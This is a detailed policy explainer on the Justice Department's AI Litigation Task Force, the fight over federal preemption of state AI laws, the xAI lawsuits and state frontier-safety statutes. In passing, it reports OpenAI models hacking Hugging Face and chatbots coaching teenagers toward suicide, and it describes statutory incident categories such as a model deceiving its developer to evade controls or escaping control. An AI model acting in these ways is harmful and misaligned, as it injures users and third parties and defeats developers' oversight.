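# AI safety groups, industry and the fight over the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force

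## What the order and the Task Force do, and what they have done so far

The AI Litigation Task Force is a group within the US Justice Department whose only job is to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence. President Donald Trump ordered its creation on December 11, 2025, in Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". In the same order, he told the Commerce Department and two federal regulators to act against state AI laws, threatened to withhold federal money from some states, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would replace many state rules with one national standard.

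In 2025 California and New York passed laws that require developers of the largest models to write protocols against catastrophes such as biological attacks and large-scale hacks, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Congress has passed nothing comparable. Venture capital firms and trade groups want national rules to replace the state ones, while AI safety and consumer groups have fought to keep the state laws. The legal argument reflects a practical disagreement about whether national uniformity or state action does more to make AI safe.

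### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which ranks the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by listing in a statute the kinds it overrides. Courts can also find that Congress did so implicitly, for example where a company could not obey both a state law and a federal one.

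Preemption can leave the states a lot of room or almost none. A federal floor is a minimum that leaves stricter state laws standing. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states have set a higher wage. A federal ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. If Congress set a ceiling on safety testing for AI models, states could not require more testing, even if the federal tests were weak.

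An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot cancel a state law unless the Constitution or Congress gives the president that power, and no statute gives him such power over AI. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with authority from Congress. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, contrasts the Task Force with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, which Congress passed. The Task Force can only bring lawsuits and coordinate within the executive branch, so a state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it. S&P Global reported that Ryan Thompson, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, advised companies to keep complying with a state law until they see an injunction.

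Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws. In May the House approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them as part of its budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In the autumn Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, but they gave up in early December. Trump signed the order days later. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the administration may now be seeking through litigation what it failed to get through legislation.

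### The order's tools

Trump gave three reasons for the order: fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; some states make companies build ideological bias into their models; and some state laws regulate business outside the state. He named one law, a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force AI models to produce false results. He made a "minimally burdensome" national framework federal policy, and the order targets state laws that conflict with it.

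Section 3 of the order covers the Task Force and gives it three grounds for challenging state laws. The first is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. In practice this means the dormant Commerce Clause, the court-made rule that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. The second is that existing federal regulations preempt the state law. Federal agencies have written few regulations on AI, so the Task Force can make little use of this ground until they write more. The third is that a law is "otherwise unlawful" in the attorney general's judgment, which allows any other constitutional argument, including free speech and equal protection.

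Section 4 of the order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those the Task Force should challenge. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may make companies disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. The disclosure category could cover safety laws, since California and New York both rely on developers disclosing how they handle risk. The order lets the Task Force challenge state laws "including, if appropriate," those on the list, so the Justice Department can sue without a Commerce referral, though Baker Botts treats a referral as a necessary first step.

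The order also threatens states' funding. Under section 5, states with laws on the list lose access to "non-deployment" money from the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment Program, a $42 billion program to extend high-speed internet. Non-deployment money is what a state has left after paying to build the networks. Agencies must also decide whether they can withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws. A state that has already passed such a law could still get its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law during the grant period. The broadband condition applies only as far as federal law allows, and Congress wrote the terms of that program, so a state that lost money could argue in court that the condition conflicts with those terms.

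Section 6 requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws. Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces, preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a company deceives its customers if it alters a truthful answer to comply with a state law, so it could not obey both that law and the federal ban.

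Under section 8, two White House advisers must draft a bill that preempts state laws that conflict with the order. They may not propose to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The order leaves room for further exemptions. The exemptions apply only to the bill, and nothing in section 3 stops the Task Force from challenging a child safety law, although ABC News reported that the White House said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

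### What the agencies have done

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force on January 9, 2026, one day before her deadline, in a staff memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). CBS News covered the memo in *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. Bondi made herself or a designee the chair and the associate attorney general the vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division and the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney general and the solicitor general, and Bondi could add others. The memo repeats the order's legal grounds and names no state law as a target.

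In November 2026, the department formed a separate task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and to be the department's main link to the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. This task force deals with people who misuse AI, not with state AI laws.

On February 19 two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to put Colorado's law and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on the Commerce list, according to S&P Global. The department had still not published the list by April 29, seven weeks after the deadline, Cooper and colleagues noted, and it does not appear to have done so since. On November 29 Broadband Breakfast, in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase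 State AI* (2026), described the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as the order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, and did not mention a list.

Without the list, other parts of the order can have little effect. States lose broadband money for having laws that Commerce has identified, and the FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes the list. In mid-June the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication that it had withheld money from any state under the order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the AP that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in the year before. The threat therefore does not seem to have deterred many legislators.

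On March 20 the White House published its recommendations for a bill, a framework that asked Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard", preempt state laws that depart from the administration's approach, and create new federal protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. The recommendations do not themselves change state law, and Congress had not enacted them by early December.

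On July 1, almost four months late, the FTC's commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. A policy statement explains how an agency reads a statute, but courts need not agree. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the commission that it had no authority to preempt state law. As Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, Colorado had also already repealed the law that the proposal used as its example.

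### The Colorado case

That law, Senate Bill 24-205, is the only state AI law that the Justice Department is known to have challenged as a party in court. Colorado enacted it in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Companies that build these systems (developers) and companies that use them (deployers) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unequal effects on protected groups as well as unequal treatment. Developers had to disclose how they trained a system and what risks of discrimination it might carry. Deployers had to run a risk management program, carry out impact assessments and tell consumers when a system played a part in a decision about them.

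Colorado's own leaders had doubts about the law. In May 2025 Governor Jared Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and several other Democrats asked the legislature to delay it until January 2027, according to a complaint later filed by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2026). Legislators could not agree on amendments and moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued Weiser in federal court in Denver on April 9, 2026. It argued that the law compelled speech and discriminated by viewpoint, in violation of the First Amendment. It also argued that the law burdened interstate commerce and that key provisions were unconstitutionally vague. Its remaining argument was about the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts how far a state may treat people differently by race or sex. The law exempted AI systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants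 in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, and xAI said that this wrote discrimination into law.

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. Weiser did not oppose the motion, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico granted it the same day. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, he did so because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies is of general public importance. He therefore did not need to consider whether the department was right about the law. It was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*.

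The department argued that the law violated equal protection in two ways. First, it said the law compelled discrimination. A company liable for unequal outcomes it never intended will monitor its system's outputs for differences between groups and adjust the system until they shrink, and the department considers that adjustment discrimination by race or sex. Second, it said the diversity exemption authorized companies to discriminate on purpose. As Cooper and colleagues observed, the department left out interstate commerce, although that is the first ground in the order. In this case, only xAI made the commerce argument, in its own complaint.

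The department has not publicly attributed the intervention to the Task Force. Its announcement (Justice Department, 2026) quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil Divisions but does not mention the Task Force. Axios asked whether the case was part of the Task Force's work and got no immediate reply. In June, seven weeks after the intervention, the Associated Press still reported that the White House had given no indication that it would go to court against a state's AI law under the order. Cooper and colleagues still think the case could well be a product of the order. That seems likely, because Colorado's law was the only one Trump had named, but it is an inference.

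The parties agreed almost at once to pause the litigation. On April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung (2026), in a *Minute Order*, granted a joint request from xAI, the department and Weiser. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to implement the law. The injunction would block the law while the case continues. Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. The pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. The order's wording is not specific to xAI, and Bloomberg Government, in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), reported it as a pause of the whole law.

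Chung reasoned that a pause would save the parties money and hurt nobody, and he decided nothing about the Constitution. Weiser gave up little, since he had told the court that he did not intend to enforce the law until his office had finished writing the rules, as StateScoop reported. Accounts that describe this as a court blocking the law make it sound like more of a win for the federal side than it was.

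Colorado then replaced the law before any judge had ruled on it. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. According to *Colorado AI law in flux*, a comparison of the two laws by the law firm McDermott, the new law drops companies' duties to prevent discriminatory results, carry out impact assessments and report to the attorney general. Deployers must still tell people when an automated system is used in an important decision, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, and offer correction of wrong data and human review. Developers must still give deployers technical documentation. For the first three years, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before enforcing the law.

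Colorado was probably going to weaken the law even without federal pressure. The bill followed recommendations from a working group that Polis had convened in the fall of 2025, before Trump signed the order. It delays the law's start to January 1, 2027, as Polis and Weiser had asked in May 2025. The timing does suggest some pressure, and the lawsuit may have hurried the legislature along.

The suit is still open, and as of November 16 the docket showed no ruling and only a lawyer's withdrawal after April. Weiser's office published draft rules on October 6, and the US Chamber of Commerce was still asking for changes on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), in the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected final rules only shortly before the law takes effect. xAI's 28 days had therefore not begun, and under the April order Weiser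 will probably be unable to enforce the new law when it takes effect in January. McDermott expects xAI and the department to challenge the replacement law as well. The department would need a different argument, because its main claim depended on a duty to prevent discriminatory outcomes that the new law no longer includes. A free speech challenge to the remaining disclosure duties could matter more for AI safety, since other states' laws also require companies to disclose information.

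### The Minnesota filing

The department does not appear to have filed its own suit against any state AI law by early December 2026. The closest it has come since Colorado is a filing in Minnesota, where xAI sued on July 27 over a ban on "nudification", the use of AI to make nude images of real people. The ban applies to anyone who runs a website, app or program that lets users make such images, whether or not they knew about it. Penalties run up to $500,000 per violation.

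On August 18 the department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without joining the case. It took no position on whether the court should block the law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. It argued that Minnesota had gone further than federal law, which requires a person to act knowingly and makes an exception for matters of public concern. It also cited Trump's call for a single national standard. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward signed the filing. His office holds the vice chair of the Task Force, but that alone does not make the filing the Task Force's work.

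Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He wrote that the state had acted against an "undisputed harm" and that xAI had waited too long to sue, as MPR News reported in *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, and xAI appealed the same day.

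## The industry case for one national set of rules

Most of the groups that had wanted Congress to override state AI laws welcomed Trump's order, though some saw it as a stopgap. Linda Moore, the head of TechNet, a network of technology executives, called it "an important step" and described the AI bills in state legislatures as "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". The US Chamber of Commerce and Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, also supported it. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought it "both prudent and justified" for the administration to step in while Congress failed to act, but conceded that executive action alone could not settle the matter. In *AFPI Applauds Trump Administration Call for Federal AI Framework*, Mahmood (2025) of the America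 First Policy Institute emphasized the institute's objection to state laws that "mandate ideological outcomes in AI systems".

### Start-ups, large states and China

The business argument starts with the fixed costs of compliance. A company that must commission an audit or assess its model for discrimination needs lawyers and compliance staff, and a large company already has them. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, make this case for "Little Tech" (their term for start-ups and open-source developers). Both work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in such companies. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law that found that small companies' profits fell by 12%, compared with less than 5% for large ones. If state AI laws work the same way, they protect the biggest AI companies from competition.

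How well the start-up argument applies depends on the law. It fits Colorado's original act, which reached ordinary businesses that used AI in hiring or lending. California's SB 53, the 2025 law on catastrophic risks, covers only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, says it requires safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. That law seems unlikely to put a start-up out of business.

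Supporters also object that a large state can in effect regulate the whole country. An AI company usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so if California requires a change, customers in Ohio get the changed model too, although they had no vote in California. As more states do this, their demands are more likely to conflict. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, counted more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states by March 2026, already more than in all of 2025.

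Bill counts overstate the burden because companies only have to obey laws that pass. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) state that more than 80% of AI bills fail and that most bills deal with narrow uses such as deepfakes. EPIC also points out that California has among the most AI laws of any state and is still home to most US AI companies. But most of those companies settled there before the laws existed, which weakens this evidence.

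The industry argues that state rules slow American companies while their Chinese rivals ignore them. OpenAI (2025) made this argument in an August 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, and asked him to imagine the Space Race if state-by-state rules had held back work on transistors. Neither OpenAI nor the trade groups estimated how much state laws delay companies or add to their expenses. A demanding federal law would slow American companies too, so the argument favors light rules as much as national ones. It does support avoiding duplication, where several states make a company do the same work in different formats.

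### Congress for development, states for use

a16z does not ask the states to stay out of AI. Perault and Ramaswamy propose that Congress govern the national market, including how companies build models, while states police harmful uses within their borders, such as fraud, discrimination and deceptive business practices. They have no quarrel, for example, with a New York bill that would create liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Laws against harmful conduct last, they argue, while laws about a technology go stale, and they give the example of a 1998 child safety law that still lists fax as a way to give consent. But that was a federal law, so it counts against technology-specific rules from Congress as well.

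The line between use and development is harder to draw than the proposal suggests. a16z lists discrimination as a matter for the states, yet Perault and Ramaswamy criticize Colorado's discrimination law because it put duties on developers as well as on the businesses using their systems. Minnesota's nudification ban similarly targets a harmful use by regulating the companies that offer the tool. If states may punish only the person who misuses a model, they cannot require its developer to prevent the misuse.

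### The constitutional argument

Perault and Ramaswamy also argue that many state AI laws may be unconstitutional under the dormant Commerce Clause, even if Congress does nothing. Bullock, of the legal think tank LawAI, presumes that the order's first ground for lawsuits refers to their argument.

Courts have derived three rules from the clause. One is that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses to help its own. The a16z paper makes little use of this rule, because few AI bills treat out-of-state businesses worse. That concession weakens its case, since courts are most ready to strike down laws that discriminate.

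Another rule limits a state's power over conduct wholly outside its borders. The paper's main example is New York's RAISE Act, in the version the legislature passed in 2025, before the governor signed it. The bill covered any model "deployed" in New York. An out-of-state developer that had never dealt with a New York customer could therefore be liable because someone else had built a New York service on its model. Open-source developers are the most exposed, since anyone can download their models and use them anywhere. Users could easily ignore a license that forbade use in New York.

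The last rule is Pike balancing, under which a court strikes down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), the Supreme Court rejected an Arizona rule on packing cantaloupes because the state's interest in it was so small. Perault and Ramaswamy count compliance costs among the burdens of state AI laws, along with the attention that developers would divert from everyday safety problems to catastrophic ones. They see almost no local benefits, arguing that RAISE and a California bill called AB 1018 impose procedures and contain no protection against harmful use. Yet by their own account, RAISE would have required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and could have kept a model that posed such a risk off the market. These requirements go beyond procedure, even if one doubts that the safeguards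 would work.

AB 1018 is their example of a law that would cost too much. It would have made developers evaluate whether their systems were likely to have unequal effects on protected groups, and show what they had done to reduce the risk. Developers would also have had to pay for outside audits, make detailed disclosures and put an employee in charge of compliance. The authors quote a legislative committee, which said the costs were unknown but "possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually statewide".

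That estimate covers local government agencies in California. Californians would bear those costs, so the costs are not a burden on interstate commerce, which is what a court would have to weigh. The estimate does suggest that this kind of work is expensive, but the authors give no figure for what an out-of-state developer would pay. They also say that a developer in Washington State who never did business in California could face liability, because nothing in the bill limits its reach to California. A judge might well read the bill more narrowly, since California courts presume that the state's laws apply only within the state unless the legislature clearly says otherwise.

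### The pork ruling

The biggest obstacle to this argument is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. Producers in other states sued, arguing that the law in effect regulated their farms.

All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid simply because it has effects in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that many valid laws have such effects in a national market. *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo by the law firm Arnold & Porter for the American Innovators Network, a start-up group, concludes that state laws are fairly secure against challenge when they regulate AI developed, deployed or sold within the state. A law that directly regulated development elsewhere, with little effect inside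 the state, would be more vulnerable. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law because it controlled sales outside the state, but it is unclear whether that reasoning extends to safety rules.

The Court split on Pike balancing. Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett thought judges had no way to weigh an economic cost against a moral benefit such as the humane treatment of animals. The other six justices wanted to keep the test. Gorsuch, Thomas, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan found the burden too small to need weighing. Farmers could raise all their pigs to California's standard, keep a separate supply for California or leave that market, and they could pass at least some of the cost on to customers. Chief Justice John Roberts and three others would have let the case go ahead, pointing to an alleged cost increase of 9.2%, or $290 million to $348 million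 in total.

Five justices considered the burden on the pork industry substantial, although Arnold & Porter and a16z both say the majority found it too small. Barrett agreed with Roberts about the burden, and voted against the producers only because she thought a court could not weigh it. The producers lost, but the five justices' view gives AI companies a slightly stronger argument than their own side's lawyers suggest.

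Perault and Ramaswamy address the ruling by arguing that AI developers lack the choices that pork farmers had. A developer cannot leave New York if other people can bring its model there, and it cannot write a safety protocol or run an audit for one state only. It also cannot easily pass on the cost when it gives the product away, as the leading AI companies do with their basic chatbots.

The burden argument is weaker where companies can use geofencing, which means blocking or changing an online service according to the user's location. Sylvain (2025), in *Why Trump’s AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, accepts that there is "something to" the argument and notes that it succeeded against a New York law on online pornography three decades ago. But he says companies can now tailor a service to each state, which removes much of the concern. Arnold & Porter also think a Pike claim is unlikely to succeed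 where geofencing is possible, and warn that a court could treat giving a product away as a business choice that the Constitution does not protect.

Geofencing does not help a developer whose model anyone can download. The best plaintiff would therefore be a small open-source developer with no business in the state, suing over a law that made it liable for what strangers did with its model. But most companies covered by state safety laws are large and run their best models on their own servers, where they can control who has access.

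Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports state AI safeguards, was much blunter. He predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" because it relied on a "flimsy and overly broad" reading of the clause "cooked up by venture capitalists", according to MacKenzie in *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*. Carson's statement gave no detailed legal argument, but Bullock argues that whether RAISE makes people safer is a policy judgment that New York's legislature has made and a federal court is unlikely to overrule. The Court noted in *Pike* that it was not dealing with a safety law, and that it had long accepted local safety regulation. "Overly broad" seems right to me for claims against frontier safety laws in general, but "flimsy" goes too far for the open-source case.

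### The missing cost data

In April 2026 the same two a16z authors, Ramaswamy and Perault, identified a problem with lawsuits on this ground. Pike balancing requires judges to compare costs and benefits, but they "almost never have the data to do this well". The Supreme Court never explained how to measure either side. The burden must be "clearly excessive" for a law to fail, so a law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, and nobody knows whether $3 or $4 would be too much. It is even harder to compare unlike things, such as a fragmented market and better cybersecurity.

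They propose that states publish estimates of costs and benefits with every AI bill and review them after the law takes effect. Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department, and the White House office that reviews federal regulations could analyze state laws too. The Justice Department would then present this evidence to judges.

Until someone collects this evidence, the states have the advantage, because a challenger has to show that a law's burden is clearly excessive. If the evidence is thin, the law stands. According to a16z, bad laws could survive this way, and good ones could be struck down because there is no record to support them. The first seems more likely, since Pike claims rarely succeed. The lack of evidence also weakens a16z's 2025 paper, which asserted that the costs of many state AI laws far outweigh the local benefits. The firm expected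 the Commerce Department's overdue list of onerous laws to supply some of the missing analysis.

If the Justice Department sued a state itself, it would also have to show that the state law injures the federal government, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm says courts may look closely at this claim because, by the order's own account, there is no national AI standard yet.

### What the president and the FTC can do

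EPIC told the FTC that Congress has declined to override state AI laws, and that neither an executive order nor a policy statement can do so instead. This objection does not answer a16z's constitutional argument, because a court can enforce the dormant Commerce Clause without any act of Congress. And, as Bullock points out, Trump did not claim that the order itself preempts anything. EPIC's objection matters most for the order's instruction to the FTC.

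EPIC disputes the FTC's theory of deception, arguing that a company deceives nobody by obeying a consumer protection law. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is often skeptical of regulation, also doubts the theory. It told the commission that it knew of no state AI law that would prevent a company from also obeying the FTC Act. Sylvain cites a precedent in which the Justice Department tried to use a federal drug law to stop doctor-assisted suicide in Oregon. The Supreme Court ruled against the department because Congress had not clearly given it that power.

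Congress could settle the question by passing a law, as most supporters of the order want. EPIC does not oppose a national standard in itself. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, argued in *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* (2025) for a federal floor that would let states respond to new risks.

### OpenAI's changing position

OpenAI has wanted national rules throughout, but it has changed its mind about what they should require and what states should do in the meantime. In March 2025 it proposed a voluntary bargain. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said companies could let the government's AI Safety Institute review their models in return for protection from liability and from state rules (Insurance Journal, 2025). In its submission to the White House that month, OpenAI acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress", as the National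 Law Review later pointed out.

In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI similarly asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if the developer had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. It also wanted exemptions for smaller developers.

Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reports that by May 2026 the push for a federal law had stalled, and OpenAI was lobbying state by state for safety laws the industry could accept. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism," in which states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts the common model. OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill, SB 315, that added mandatory outside audits to the kind of disclosure rules California and New York already had. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group that has often criticized OpenAI, said he was pleasantly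 surprised.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes a federal law that builds on the California, New York and Illinois measures. It would require risk evaluations, annual audits and incident reports, and protect whistleblowers. A federal center would eventually test the most capable models before release, but could not block them. Once this system is in place, OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks and leave states free to legislate on matters such as child safety and electricity. This division between federal and state law is close to a16z's, but OpenAI's plan places much heavier duties on the largest developers.

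In July, Lehane (2026) still warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* of a "patchwork" and said states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. But in September, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*: "Until Congress acts, states should continue to move to fill the vacuum". OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organizations qualified to assess AI risks. Lehane said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He neither repeated nor withdrew the call for preemption.

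Stricter rules can also serve OpenAI's interests. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company's August request to California over SB 53 could hold back competitors and protect its lead. OpenAI made the request a month after its models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, when it had reason to show regulators that it took safety seriously.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, which is campaigning to preempt state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, contrasts that campaign with Lehane's work in the states. Brockman's donations are personal, and OpenAI's published position, as set out by Lehane, is to support state safety laws now and a single federal law to replace them later.

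## The safety and consumer groups' case for state laws

The order's critics mainly object that Trump attacked state protections without offering federal ones to replace them. MacKenzie, writing for ARI, quoted the group's Brad Carson as saying that the order targeted state safeguards "without any replacement at the federal level". The Center for Humane Technology warned in *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* that this would leave nobody to hold AI companies accountable.

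### Who the critics are

Encode, like ARI, works on advanced AI. It is a small advocacy group that warns AI could enable bioweapons or "entirely escape human control". It formally sponsored California's SB 53, helped pass New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law, and says it built and still runs the coalition against preemption in Congress. Its donors include the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk. It refuses money from corporations and executives at the top AI companies. The list of achievements on its website includes the 2025 defeat of the ten-year moratorium but does not mention the order or the Task Force.

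The consumer groups care more about harms that people already suffer. The Center for Humane Technology says chatbots "coached" two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, toward suicide. It compares AI with social media, where states acted to protect consumers. In *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies' Christmas Wish*, Public Citizen's co-president, Robert Weissman, listed state action on deepfakes, pricing algorithms and data centers' use of water and electricity. He called the order a reward to an industry that had spent at least $1.1 billion on campaign contributions and lobbying during and since the last election cycle.

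One grievance is that the order leaves the Task Force free to challenge child safety laws. In *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accused the administration of breaking its promise to exempt such laws.

Only the states have acted on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Critics sometimes say the same of AI as a whole, which is a slight exaggeration, since Encode's own list includes the Take It Down Act, a federal law that made deepfake pornography a crime.

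### What they would accept from Congress

EPIC states its terms most clearly by calling for a federal floor. Carson's complaint that nothing would replace the state laws suggests that a good enough federal law could change ARI's view, but he does not describe one in his statement. The Center for Humane Technology wants the White House to leave the states alone while federal policymakers develop national standards, which rules out preempting state laws before those standards exist.

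Many supporters of preemption want Congress to block state laws before it has agreed on a federal framework. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a group of organizations asked Congress in January to override certain state AI laws for a limited period while it worked out a lasting framework. If Congress then failed to agree on one, as it has so far, the states would have lost that time for nothing.

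In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, offered a draft bill that was closer to a trade. It included measures on catastrophic risk and would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. ARI hosted a press conference against it, where law professor Zephyr Teachout called it "an incredibly broad preemption regime", according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). A safety group also thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These critics were unwilling to give up state laws for that bill, but this is weaker evidence of whether they would do so for a strong one.

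Trahan has since proposed a floor, close to what EPIC asks for. Even a floor could cause disputes, because somebody has to decide which state laws are "more protective", as Broadband Breakfast noted. A state might require a short accident report within three days while Congress requires a full one within two weeks, and it isn't obvious which protects people more.

Preemption proposals often spare "generally applicable" state laws, such as those on fraud or negligence. An article in Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that companies tell legislatures considering AI laws that general law is enough, but when sued under general law, they say it was never meant for AI. The article cites lawsuits against chatbot developers over suicides and violence. If courts accept the second argument, a bill that spared only general laws would protect people much less than it appears to.

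In late 2025 the legal think tank LawAI thought the negotiations would most likely end without a deal, because industry and its opponents might not find terms both could accept.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

If preemption succeeds, the most important laws that safety groups stand to lose are SB 53 and RAISE. Both apply to companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and most of the duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies may meet these thresholds now, though the number could grow quickly by 2030.

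A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The laws define these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

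The developer must publish a report with each new model that includes how far outside evaluators took part in testing it. Every three months it must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company. This matters because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before the public hears of it. It must also report "critical safety incidents", such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls. Illinois copied most of this in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. KPMG gives these differences between the laws:

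| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
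| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

None of the three laws sets a minimum level of safety for models. Each company writes its own framework, so a company could comply with an undemanding one. The laws do let the attorney general sue a company that does not follow its framework or makes materially false statements about its risks. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million.

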